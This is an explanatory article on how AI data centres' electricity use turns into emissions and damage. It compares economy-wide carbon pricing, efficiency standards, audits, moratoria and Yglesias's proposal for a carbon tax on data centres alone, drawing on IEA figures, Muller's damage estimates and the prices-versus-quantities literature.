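# Regulating AI's Energy Use: Carbon Pricing, Efficiency Standards, Audits and Bans

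## How AI's electricity use becomes emissions, and where rules can act

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centres use electricity day and night, and in most countries power plants that burn coal or natural gas supply part of it. Those plants emit carbon dioxide, which warms the climate, and other pollutants that harm the people who breathe them. Economists call this damage an externality because it falls on people who neither caused it nor agreed to it.

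Governments disagree about how to limit the harm. Some economists would put a price on carbon dioxide from every source and add no rules specific to computing. Other proposals single out data centres, with charges, efficiency rules, compulsory reports or bans on new construction. The disagreement is partly economic and partly political, but the proposals also act at different stages between a chatbot's answer and a power plant's emissions.

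### From a chatbot's answer to a power plant

A developer first trains a model, using large clusters of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers repeatedly until it predicts its training data well. The chips then run the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Both stages require an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat. The building therefore needs chillers, pumps and fans, which also use electricity.

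The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose statistics most of this debate relies on, estimates that a single 100-megawatt AI site uses about as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the IEA expects that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

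The electricity an AI request uses depends heavily on the task. The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. (A terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours; a kilowatt-hour, or kWh, runs a 1,000-watt heater for an hour.) But generating video, working through a long chain of reasoning, or acting as an agent that carries out many steps unsupervised can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

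Most data centres buy their power from the public grid. In the United States, where developers can wait years for a connection, some are building gas-fired plants at the data centre. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site generation worldwide by 2030, and calculates that developers must build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the site's demand to keep the supply reliable.

### The four terms

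One equation holds the whole chain:

**emissions = computing done × energy per unit of computing × PUE × carbon intensity**

*Computing done* is the amount of work, measured in answers given, models trained or chip operations. *Energy per unit of computing* is the electricity the servers use for each of those units. *PUE*, short for power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads use 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for every kWh the servers use. The ideal is 1.0. PUE does not measure how much useful work the servers do, which is a weakness when regulators make it a target. *Carbon intensity* is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity, in grams per kWh or tonnes per megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh).

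A hypothetical service that gives a billion answers, each using 0.3 watt-hours at the servers, uses 300 megawatt-hours. A PUE of 1.2 raises that to 360 megawatt-hours. If the electricity carries 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the billion answers cause 144 tonnes of emissions. Halving any one of the four terms would halve the total if the other three stayed the same.

That proviso matters because the equation is an identity, true by definition, and cannot show how a change in one term affects another. If cheaper answers lead people to ask for more of them, the amount of computing rises as energy per answer falls. An "answer" in 2026 may also involve far more arithmetic than one did in 2023, so the energy used for a simple text query can fall while the energy used for the average request rises. The equation also leaves out the emissions from making chips, constructing buildings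 and running backup diesel generators.

Even so, it is useful for analysing forecasts. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the IEA's latest projection, from its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, that electricity use by data centres will double by the end of the decade while their carbon dioxide emissions rise by 70 per cent. Electricity use is the product of the first three terms. If it doubles and emissions grow only 1.7-fold, carbon intensity must fall by about 15 per cent. The IEA therefore expects cleaner power to offset some, but far from all, of the growth in demand.

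### Average and marginal emissions

Carbon intensity is the hardest of the four terms to determine because a grid mixes power from many plants, and nobody can trace a given kilowatt-hour to one of them. Analysts use two methods, which can give very different results.

The average method divides all the emissions of a grid by all its electricity. The marginal method measures how much emissions rise when demand goes up by one unit. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) compiles emission factors for American plants that work out to roughly 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for gas power and 930 for coal. Suppose a grid gets half its power from gas and half from nuclear plants and wind farms. Its average is then about 200 grams. When a data centre connects, the nuclear plants and wind farms are already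 producing all they can, so a gas plant burns more fuel and the marginal figure is 400 grams, twice the average. If the only plant with spare capacity burns coal, the marginal figure is 930 grams. On a windy night when the grid has more power than it can use, it may be close to zero.

The average figure is used to divide existing emissions among customers. The marginal figure estimates how emissions would change if a data centre were bigger, smaller or somewhere else, so it is the relevant one for most policy choices. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid recommend it for assessing growth in data-centre demand, and note that fossil-fuel plants, chiefly gas, frequently meet such increases in the United States. The marginal figure is harder to measure because the plant that responds varies by hour and by place. Over several years, it also depends on which new plants utilities build to serve the extra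 load. On-site generation mostly avoids this difficulty because the extra emissions come from the site's own turbines.

The best-known American estimates use averages. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, covers 403 "hyperscale" sites, the largest class of data centre, over the year to April 2025. The researchers matched each site to the power plants in its part of the grid and assigned it a share of those plants' emissions. The sites used about 94 TWh, almost 60 per cent of it from fossil fuels, and accounted for more than 52 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their carbon intensity was 52 per cent above the national average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour. Because the method gives each site its region's power mix, that gap reflects where companies chose to build; Virginia alone has 142 of the 403 sites.

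### Where each policy acts

The proposals fall into four families.

- **Prices** make someone pay for emissions or electricity. A carbon price is a charge per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, which a government sets directly by a tax or indirectly by issuing a capped number of tradable permits; a narrower version charges data centres alone.
- **Standards** prescribe performance. An efficiency standard sets a minimum performance per unit of output without limiting total output, while a clean-power rule requires a data centre or its supplier to use low-carbon electricity.
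- **Reporting and audits** oblige operators to disclose their energy figures, or to let an inspector, often an accredited outsider, examine how a site uses energy and where it could save.
- **Moratoria, bans and caps** stop or limit the building or running of data centres, for a time or permanently.

| Term | Typical unit | Policies that act on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Computing done | answers, training runs, chip operations | carbon price; moratorium, ban or cap |
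| Energy per unit of computing | kWh per answer | carbon price; efficiency standard for servers and chips |
| PUE | none (a ratio) | carbon price; efficiency standard for buildings and cooling |
| Carbon intensity | grams per kWh | carbon price; clean-power rule |

A carbon price appears in every row because it works through the cost of electricity. Coal power emits more than twice as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as gas power, so a carbon price raises its cost most and gives generators a reason to switch fuels. The more of this cost generators pass on, the more expensive electricity becomes, which gives data-centre operators a reason to buy more efficient chips, improve their cooling and drop the computing they value least. How strongly they respond is disputed. A flat charge per kilowatt-hour on data centres gives operators the same incentives but gives generators no reason to switch fuels.

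Reporting and audits appear in no row because they supply figures for the terms but do not change them unless an operator, a customer or a regulator acts on the figures. The European Union is pursuing both disclosure and standards. On 21 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a common rating scheme for data centres and opened a consultation on minimum performance standards, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The Commission plans to propose the standards as law in the second quarter of 2027.

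### How much electricity, and how much of it for AI

The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. That was about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. The agency's forecast for 2030 has risen from 945 TWh in *Energy demand from AI* (2025) to 950 TWh in April 2026 and roughly 1,000 TWh in November 2026. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), the newest figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it is a projection under one set of policy assumptions. Data centres would use about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, still a modest share.

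Data centres account for a much larger share of electricity use in the United States. In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026), the economist Nicholas Muller of Carnegie Mellon University counts about 2,800 working facilities that used 251 TWh in 2025, or 5 to 6 per cent of the country's electricity generation. His total includes 121 cryptocurrency mines, which used a fifth of the electricity. For 432 hyperscale sites he gets 103 TWh, reasonably close to the 94 TWh that Guidi and colleagues found for 403 sites over a slightly earlier period. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite a share of 4.4 per cent of American electricity use in 2023, but the projections they cite vary widely, from 6.7 to 12 per cent for 2028 and from 9 to 17 per cent for 2030.

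Countries differ in how much electricity their data centres use and in the energy sources that generate it. Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for American data centres by 2030 and coal to supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, while renewables meet about 70 per cent of the need in the European Union. The same computation will therefore cause very different emissions depending on where a company runs it.

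AI's share of data-centre electricity use is the least certain figure in the field, because companies run AI alongside other work and seldom publish separate figures. Muller cites a 2025 estimate that AI accounts for roughly 15 per cent of data-centre energy. The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030. If 15 per cent was right for 2024, the IEA's growth rates would put the share near 19 per cent in 2025 and 29 per cent in 2030. This calculation is rough because electricity use at AI-focused data centres is not quite the same as electricity use by AI.

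### What the pollution costs

Muller then puts a dollar value on the emissions. He estimates each facility's annual electricity use by multiplying the power its equipment uses by its PUE and the hours in a year, assuming that sites run at 55 per cent of capacity. He multiplies this by the regional grid's average emission rates, so his estimate assigns each facility a share of existing pollution and does not measure what one more data centre would add.

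The damage has two parts. For local air pollution, Muller uses a model called AP4, which estimates how power plant emissions change the concentration of fine particles in the air of each American county. It then estimates the additional early deaths from those changes, using the number of people in each age group, their existing risk of death, and relationships found in epidemiological studies. Muller values each death at about $10 million, the "value of a statistical life" that the US Environmental Protection Agency had preferred, adjusted to 2025 dollars. This figure is based on how much money people will give up to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Muller leaves out nonfatal illness, partly to avoid counting the same harm twice.

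For carbon dioxide, he uses the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the present value of all future harm from emitting one more tonne. In his main case, he uses the Biden administration's figure of about $190 a tonne.

The damage for 2025 totals $24.6 billion, of which carbon dioxide accounts for $20 billion. At $190 per tonne, that $20 billion corresponds to about 105 million tonnes, or some 420 grams per kilowatt-hour. The total damage is $101 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average commercial electricity price of $134. In six of the ten states with the largest totals, the damage per megawatt-hour exceeds the price.

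The estimate depends on its assumptions, especially the value of carbon. With an earlier official figure of $50 a tonne, the total drops to $9.9 billion. If data centres run at 75 per cent of capacity, it rises to $33.6 billion, and a stronger link between fine particles and deaths gives $30.7 billion. Muller therefore reports a range of roughly $10 billion to $33 billion. He estimates, more tentatively, that facilities companies had planned but not yet opened would add another $20.8 billion a year.

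Muller puts the national damage at about 5 per cent of the industry's value added, meaning its contribution to gross domestic product (GDP). In Wyoming the damage is about twice the industry's value added, and in North Dakota it is more than five times. These state ratios can mislead because the value of a data centre's work is often recorded elsewhere. California has 37 per cent of the industry's value added and 2 per cent of the damage, while Virginia has under 3 per cent of the value added and nearly 18 per cent of the damage.

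Applying the 15 per cent share, Muller attributes 38 TWh of electricity use and $3.7 billion of the damage to AI. At 19 per cent, the damage would be about $4.7 billion. He estimates that $3.7 billion would equal 2.4 per cent of the economic gain if AI raised American GDP by 0.5 per cent, and about 12 per cent of the gain if it raised GDP by 0.1 per cent. This comparison weighs the pollution from AI as a whole against its benefits, but a regulator needs to know how much of the $3.7 billion operators and power companies could avoid, and at what cost.

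## The case for pricing carbon across the whole economy

The argument for a single carbon price, with no rules specific to computing, has four steps:

1. The harm comes from emissions and not from computing. A data centre that runs entirely on wind power adds almost nothing to climate change, however much electricity it uses.
2. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same climate damage whether it came from a data centre, a steelworks or a family car, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere.
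3. Regulators cannot know which uses of computing are worth their emissions.
4. Governments should therefore charge for the tonne and leave the choice to the people who pay.

The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the reasoning in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which distinguished an investor's return from the return to society. A factory owner who prevents smoke pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to the neighbours, so owners prevent too little of it. Pigou called factory smoke a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" and listed damage to buildings and vegetables, extra washing and cleaning, and additional artificial light. The factory and its customers have no reason to fix this in their contracts, because the people who suffer are not parties to them. But the state can close the gap between private and social returns with taxes and subsidies. Pigou's examples included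 taxes on alcohol and petrol. Economists now call a tax that matches the damage an activity does to others a Pigouvian tax.

In *Artificial intelligence underscores the need for carbon pricing*, the newsletter writer energyprof applies this to AI, relying most on the third step. Energyprof argues that nobody can make a reasonable case for or against using huge amounts of energy on AI, because nobody knows how valuable it will be. Choosing the energy sources is just as hard, and energyprof thinks any expert who claims to know the answer is wrong. With a carbon price in their electricity bills, technology companies could judge for themselves whether an application is worth running and which power source to use. They would act "as if they cared about the planet", whether or not they do. Without a carbon price, energyprof expects either a surge in gas use or needlessly expensive clean power,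 depending on which subsidies and rules happen to apply.

Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reach a similar conclusion in the IMF's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024). They consider a broad carbon price, coordinated across countries, the best way to curb emissions because it encourages people to burn less fossil fuel, switch to cleaner power and use energy more efficiently, all at once. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, accepts part of this argument. Its *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* argues that electricity use is a policy problem only when it leads to a concrete harm, such as environmental damage or higher household bills. But its main recommendations concern measurement, grid rules and water accounting rather than a carbon price.

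### Two firms and fifty tonnes

The economic case for a carbon price depends on some emissions being much cheaper to avoid than others. Suppose two firms must cut 50 tonnes between them. After a firm has cut q tonnes, the marginal cost of cutting one more is 2q dollars for Firm A and 8q dollars for Firm B. Adding up the marginal costs from zero to q gives a total cost of q² dollars for A and 4q² dollars for B.

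If a regulator orders each firm to cut 25 tonnes, firm A spends $625 and firm B spends $2,500, for a total of $3,125. B's last tonne costs $200, while A's costs only $50. If B cut one tonne less and A one tonne more, total emissions would stay the same and the firms would together save nearly $150. Further swaps save money until the two marginal costs are equal, at $80, when A cuts 40 tonnes and B cuts 10.

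| Rule | A cuts (tonnes) | B cuts (tonnes) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 25 | 25 | $3,125 |
| Price of $80 a tonne | 40 | 10 | $2,000 |
| Rule for firm B only | 0 | 50 | $10,000 |

The last row shows why economists object to singling out one industry. If data centres are like firm B, a rule that applies only to them costs five times as much as a price that applies to everyone, for the same climate benefit. If they are like firm A, the extra cost is much smaller ($2,500 against $2,000). Which firm they resemble is an empirical question.

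A regulator would need to know both firms' cost curves to order cuts of 40 and 10 tonnes directly, but can achieve the same cuts with a price without knowing either curve. At $80 a tonne, firm A cuts emissions for as long as cutting another tonne costs less than paying the charge, and it stops at 40 tonnes. Firm B does the same and stops at 10. Neither firm has to reveal its costs or know the other's. The general principle comes from an earlier chapter of *The Economics of Welfare*, in which Pigou argues that a country's resources produce the most when the marginal return to society is the same in every use.

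Supporters sometimes overstate what this proves. A price of $60 would lead the firms to cut 30 and 7.5 tonnes. That is the cheapest way to cut 37.5 tonnes, but it is well short of 50. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), pointed out that a planner needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right total quantity. He thought economists had "at least a vague preference" for prices that economic theory did little to justify as a general rule. His analysis does support the advantage shown in the example, that a single price makes high-cost producers do less and low-cost producers do more. This matters more when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, which describes the sources of carbon dioxide well.

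The firms also pay more than the table shows, because they owe tax on their remaining emissions. If each initially emitted 100 tonnes, they would still emit 60 and 90 tonnes after the cuts and owe $12,000 in tax. Society doesn't lose this money, since the government can return it or cut other taxes. But the firms pay $14,000 in total, compared with $3,125 under the wasteful equal-cuts rule, which is one reason carbon prices meet political resistance.

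### Tax or cap

A government can set the price through a tax or through a cap on tradable permits. In the example, permits for 150 tonnes would trade at $80, with the same result. The choice matters when the regulator has misjudged the costs. Pizer's *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* explains that a tax fixes the marginal cost of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a cap does the reverse.

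Suppose every tonne turns out to cost $16 more to cut than the regulator expected. Under the $80 tax, the firms stop at 40 tonnes instead of 50. Under the cap they still cut 50, and the permit price rises to $96. The better result depends on how damage varies with emissions:

- If every tonne does $80 of damage, 40 tonnes is now the right amount to cut. The tax achieves it exactly, and the cap wastes $80 on cuts that cost more than the damage they prevent.
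- If damage rises steeply, by $4.80 a tonne for each tonne short of the target, missing the target is expensive. The cap then beats the tax by $160.

Weitzman's general formula is

**Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²**

Here Δ is the tax's expected advantage over a cap in dollars, σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, c is the slope of marginal cost, and b is the slope of marginal damage. The tax is better than the cap when marginal cost rises more steeply than marginal damage (c greater than b), and worse when it rises less steeply. Uncertainty about damage doesn't affect the comparison if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs.

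The formula seems to favour a tax on carbon dioxide. The gas accumulates over many decades, so one year's emissions barely change the total and each tonne does about as much harm as the next. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extend Weitzman's analysis to pollutants that accumulate and calculate that a price would produce several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit.

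However, the result depends on being able to assign probabilities to the costs. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, argues that nobody can do this for climate policy. If regulators are deeply unsure how steeply costs rise and want to guard against the worst case, the best permit scheme is strictly more efficient than the best tax. Weitzman had a similar worry, because in his model a badly chosen price can be disastrous in many more situations than a badly chosen quantity can.

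AI adds to the uncertainty because forecasts of data centres' electricity use vary widely. An unexpected boom in AI raises emissions under a tax, whereas under a binding cap it raises the permit price for everyone else and leaves total emissions unchanged. (Similarly, when one source under the cap cuts its emissions, it frees permits for others, which economists call the waterbed effect.) A government that cares most about meeting an emissions target therefore has a good reason to choose the cap.

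### Why a tax on electricity is a poorer tool

An electricity tax charges wind and coal power at the same rate, though a government might prefer it to a carbon tax because electricity is easy to meter. The comparison of the two taxes below uses the emission factors given earlier, 400 grams per kilowatt-hour for gas and 930 for coal.

| Source | Carbon tax of $80 a tonne, per megawatt-hour | Flat electricity tax, per megawatt-hour |
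|---|---|---|
| Wind | $0 | $32 |
| Gas | $32 | $32 |
| Coal | $74 | $32 |

The flat electricity tax matches the damage done by gas power, but it also taxes wind power, which does no such damage, and covers less than half the damage done by coal power. A generator that chooses gas over coal saves $42 per megawatt-hour under the carbon tax and nothing under the electricity tax. A data centre also saves no electricity tax by moving its work from an hour when coal plants are running to a windy one. An electricity tax that applies only to power bought from the grid misses on-site gas turbines, whereas a tax on the carbon content of fuel covers them automatically.

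The right tax on electricity depends on how the electricity is generated, so it varies from country to country. In an earlier paper on cryptocurrency mining, Hebous and Vernon (2023) calculate an average corrective tax of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The IMF economists suggest a lower rate for data centres because crypto mines tend to use dirtier power. They treat such taxes as a fallback for a world without a global carbon price. They would also give credits to companies that sign contracts for zero-emission power, which would make the electricity tax work more like a carbon tax.

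### Harms that a carbon price does not cover

The argument so far leaves out harms other than those from carbon dioxide, such as local air pollution. Local air pollution accounts for about $4.6 billion of the yearly damage that Muller attributes to American data centres. That is under a fifth of the total if a tonne of carbon dioxide is valued at $190, but nearly half if it is valued at $50. Hebous and Vernon's tax on crypto mining almost doubles, to 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, once they include air pollution. A uniform price also works poorly for fine particles, because the harm from a tonne depends on how many people live downwind.

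A carbon price does reduce some of this pollution as a side effect, since a coal plant that burns less coal emits less of everything. It is less clear how much this improves people's health in practice. Cuevas, Nachtigall and colleagues (2024), in *Health co-benefits and trade-offs of carbon pricing*, found 58 relevant publications, all of them modelling studies.

Household electricity bills are a separate problem. According to HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026), wholesale prices could rise by 20 to 40 per cent in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas. A carbon price would do nothing to prevent this, and would push prices up further on a grid that burns coal or gas.

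When data centres bid up the price of power, households pay more for each kilowatt-hour they were already buying, and generators gain the same amount. Economists would call this a transfer of money, not a waste of resources. Pigou used the same logic to argue that inventors need not compensate established producers when new inventions lower prices. The transfer can still be unfair, and governments may want to offset it.

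The second cause is a real failure. Utilities build lines and power plants for the demand they expect from data centres, and if that demand does not appear, they may recover the cost from other customers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a rule in Ohio that makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. ITIF also blames the rules of some regional electricity markets. Where utilities pay generators a reservation fee based on forecast demand, household bills can rise before anyone has built a data centre.

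Water and noise are local as well. ITIF points out that the harm from using water depends on where a data centre withdraws it and whether it returns it. A carbon price does not reflect these differences, and it might make matters worse if operators saved electricity by switching to cooling systems that evaporate more water. It also does not stop a company from building a noisy plant next to houses. Here Pigou wanted local authorities, rather than taxes, to control what people built and where, because he thought no "invisible hand" could produce a well-planned town from the separate decisions of builders.

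Another weakness is that the people who receive a price signal cannot always act on it. Many companies rent space in shared "colocation" data centres, where the tenant supplies the servers and the landlord supplies the power and cooling. If the rent includes a fixed sum for electricity, a tenant gains nothing by choosing an efficient server. Pigou discussed a similar problem, in which tenant farmers neglected land they would soon have to hand back. Chatbot users know even less about the energy each answer uses, but this matters less than it might seem, because the company that runs the model sees its electricity costs and can change the model, the chips or the price.

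Innovation has its own market failure because research produces benefits that investors cannot charge for. Pigou considered research the most important case of this problem, since competitors copy an improvement and the gain soon passes to the public in lower prices. Companies will therefore spend too little on developing more efficient chips or cleaner power plants, even when the carbon price is right. On this point, energyprof agrees that carbon pricing "does not encourage long-term innovation in key sectors".

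Finally, letting users decide assumes that what they will pay for AI reflects what it is worth to society. Faivre and Cen list several harms to other people, including lost jobs, misinformation and invasions of privacy. Muller notes a bias in the opposite direction, since GDP does not capture benefits that spill over to others. But these harms and benefits have little to do with carbon, and an energy regulator is poorly equipped to correct for them.

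### A separate tool for each failure

The economists' reply is that each separate failure needs its own remedy. Pigou's chapter already works this way, with taxes on some harms, subsidies for research, free public advice for farmers, and planning law for towns. Applied to data centres, the list might look like this:

| Failure | Separate tool |
|---|---|
| Local air pollution | a charge or limit on each pollutant, stricter where more people are exposed |
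| Grid costs shifted to households | minimum payments for contracted capacity |
| Water shortages | charges for water, or incentives for low-water cooling in dry areas |
| Noise and location | planning rules |
| Poor information | published figures, labels or audits |
| Too little research | patents and public grants |

Faivre and Cen show why a tax has to closely match the problem it is meant to solve. A tax on electricity use rewards a data centre for using less, while a tax on reserved capacity rewards it for predicting its needs accurately. A government that wants to protect households from the cost of unused power lines needs to tax reserved capacity, and a tax on electricity use would be a poor substitute.

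This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up much of the original claim. Several of these tools apply specifically to data centres, so a government that follows the advice is no longer leaving computing alone. This leaves the narrower claim that where a carbon price already covers the emissions at the right level, governments should not add rules solely to cut carbon.

Setting the price at the right level is hard. In energyprof's view, it must be high enough to matter and low enough not to ruin the economy, and scientists and economists can work it out, but they have not agreed so far. Modern Power Systems' *AI's economic gains outweigh carbon cost, says the IMF* reports an IMF estimate that AI's extra emissions from 2025 to 2030 would do $50.7 billion to $66.3 billion of damage, with each tonne valued at $39. At the $190 that Muller uses, the same emissions would do about $250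 billion to $320 billion of damage. The charge on a megawatt-hour of gas power would be about $16 at the lower value, which is a minor expense, and about $76 at the higher one, which is more than half the average American commercial electricity price. Hebous and Vernon-Lin instead work from the goal of limiting warming to 2 degrees, which they find would take measures equivalent to $85 a tonne by 2030.

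### What carbon prices have achieved

Most carbon prices so far have been much lower than that, and they have still cut emissions. The most thorough review is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024). It screened 16,748 studies and kept 80 that estimated the causal effect of a real carbon price, mostly by comparing regulated places or firms with similar unregulated ones. These 80 studies cover 21 schemes.

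Introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by an average of 10.4 per cent compared with what they would otherwise have been. The average falls to 6.8 per cent after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect. The reduction was statistically significant for 17 of the schemes, ranging from about 5 to 21 per cent before the correction. An earlier, widely cited review put the effect at 0 to 2 per cent, but it had no formal method for combining its studies.

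| Scheme | Average price per tonne (2010 US dollars) | Estimated cut before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (power plants, north-eastern US) | $3 | 21% |
| Eight Chinese pilot permit schemes | below $8 | 13.1% |
| EU Emissions Trading System | $20 | 7.3% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |

The schemes with the lowest prices had the largest cuts, but Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues do not conclude that low prices work better. Cutting emissions is probably cheaper in China than in Europe, and the start of a scheme may persuade companies that the government is serious about climate policy. The American scheme began around the time that shale drilling made gas much cheaper, which helped power companies switch from coal. Within a single scheme, a higher price should still cut emissions more. Other reviews have found that a 1 per cent rise in the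 price of a fuel reduces its use by 0.31 to 0.85 per cent in the long run.

The quality of the evidence is uneven. The reviewers judged 46 per cent of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias, although leaving these out barely changed the average. Only about 30 per cent of the estimates had adequate statistical power. Fewer than ten studies cover schemes with an average price above $30, so any estimate of the effect of a price of $85 or $190 is largely an extrapolation. Some schemes, such as Australia's carbon tax, which the government repealed after two years, did not last long enough for a proper test.

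None of these results is specific to data centres, so they don't show how far AI companies would respond to a carbon price. As a rough guide to scale, though, a cut of 7 to 10 per cent would reduce the IEA's projected 70 per cent rise in data-centre emissions to a rise of between 50 and 60 per cent.

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, looked for sudden, lasting falls in emissions in 41 countries from 1998 to 2022, then checked which of about 1,500 policies had changed at about the same time. They used a statistical model to predict each sector's emissions from economic output, population, weather and trends in comparable countries, and an algorithm to find large drops below the prediction. The algorithm detected 69 such drops, of which 63 came within about two years of a new or stricter policy. The drops averaged 19.4 per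 cent overall and 26 per cent in electricity.

Most of the drops coincided with two or more policies. Bans, subsidies and building codes usually had larger effects in combination, or appeared only in combination. For example, bans and phase-outs of fossil-fuel heating coincided with a 13 per cent drop on their own and a 32 per cent drop as part of a mix. Taxation, which here includes carbon taxes, permit schemes and fuel taxes, was the only instrument that did about as well or better alone in every sector. Pricing did particularly well in industries run by profit-maximising firms, which is encouraging for applying it to data centres.

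Yet the study is weaker evidence for relying on a carbon price alone than this suggests. The United Kingdom set a minimum carbon price for its power producers in 2013, and the algorithm detected large falls in electricity emissions in 2015 and 2016. But over the same period the government held auctions for renewable power, tightened air-pollution standards and announced the end of coal plants. Stechemesser and colleagues cannot say how much each policy contributed. Their method detects only drops of at least 4.5 to 13 per cent, so it misses policies with smaller effects. The 63 successes are also a small fraction of the 1,500 policies.

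The results are weakest where much of the dirtiest electricity is generated. In the power sectors of developing and transitioning economies, which in the study include China, Stechemesser and colleagues found no large drop in emissions attributable to pricing, though they had few cases to work with. Pricing made up about 13 per cent of policy changes there. One likely reason is that many of these governments control electricity markets, so a carbon charge may never reach customers' bills. OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) adds that low prices were part of the reason. To affect an AI data centre on a coal-heavy Chinese grid, a carbon price would therefore need to be higher than past ones, and the electricity market would have to pass it on.

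## The case for charging data centres alone

A carbon price cuts emissions only while it stays in force, and several governments have repealed or weakened theirs. In Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* (2026), the American commentator Matthew Yglesias proposes avoiding this problem by making only data centres pay a carbon tax. He argues that this could work because voters, who hate carbon pricing, also hate data centres.

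### Yglesias's proposal

Yglesias thinks most complaints about data centres' water use and their effect on electricity bills are overblown, and he values the tax revenue they bring to local governments. But he takes their carbon dioxide emissions seriously. Data centres emit little compared with agriculture or heavy industry, yet many states and organisations set their climate targets before the AI boom, and a large new source of electricity demand makes those targets much harder to meet.

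Yglesias does not conclude that the data centres should go away. He imagines a machine, the National Cancer Shield, that would prevent all cancer in America but need 100 TWh of new electricity. He thinks the country would rightly build it and would run it partly on gas, the fastest and cheapest option. Even if wind and solar farms supplied the power, those farms could no longer replace existing coal and gas plants. Emissions would be higher than without the machine, but people would still be better off. AI does not cure cancer, but Yglesias takes the money investors are putting into it as evidence that it is valuable. He suspects that some environmentalists call AI a bubble to avoid an awkward choice between accepting more warming and paying more to meet the old targets.

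He argues for a tax because extra warming harms the whole world, and people in hot, poor countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh most of all. American voters might force AI companies to share their gains at home, but he doubts that democratic politics would make them share with the poor abroad. He would therefore set the tax to reflect the global social cost of carbon, which includes foreigners' losses. The tax would reduce the harm to them, although he does not propose sending them the revenue.

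At the $190 a tonne that Muller uses, such a tax would cost American data centres about $20 billion a year. That is roughly $80 per megawatt-hour, or 60 per cent of the average commercial electricity price. Users would hardly notice it on simple requests. The billion short answers in the earlier example caused 144 tonnes of emissions, so the tax on all of them would be about $27,000. This supports Yglesias's claim that the tax would have no "consumer-facing price", the feature he thinks voters object to.

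A tax that applied only in the United States could send computing abroad, a risk the IMF also raises. Yglesias would therefore penalise American companies that use data centres in countries without a carbon price. He leaves the details open, but one version would charge a company for the emissions of the computing it buys abroad, minus any carbon price already paid there. A foreign government could then introduce its own carbon price and collect money that would otherwise go to the US Treasury, so the penalty might "level up" policy elsewhere, as he hopes. But American regulators would need reliable figures from sites they cannot inspect, and the penalty would not apply to foreign AI companies.

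### Which carbon prices voters reject

Canada is the best evidence for Yglesias's view of voters. From 2019 its federal government charged for the carbon in household fuels and returned most of the money in regular payments. That should have made the charge about as popular as a carbon price can be. But the opposition campaigned against it for years, and in 2025 Mark Carney, a new prime minister from the party that had introduced it, set the rate to zero. Large industrial emitters still pay. The European Union has also been most cautious about household fuels. In 2025 it agreed to delay a new carbon market for heating and road fuel from 2027 to 2028. Power plants and heavy industry remain in its older market, though some governments want to loosen it.

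The record is more mixed in the north-eastern United States, where the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) makes power plants buy permits. Pennsylvania adopted a rule to join in 2022, but lawsuits kept it from taking effect, and the state abandoned the plan in a budget deal in November 2025. Virginia joined in 2021, left at the end of 2023 under a Republican governor, and has since rejoined under a Democratic governor, as Hafner reports in *Virginia is back in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2026).

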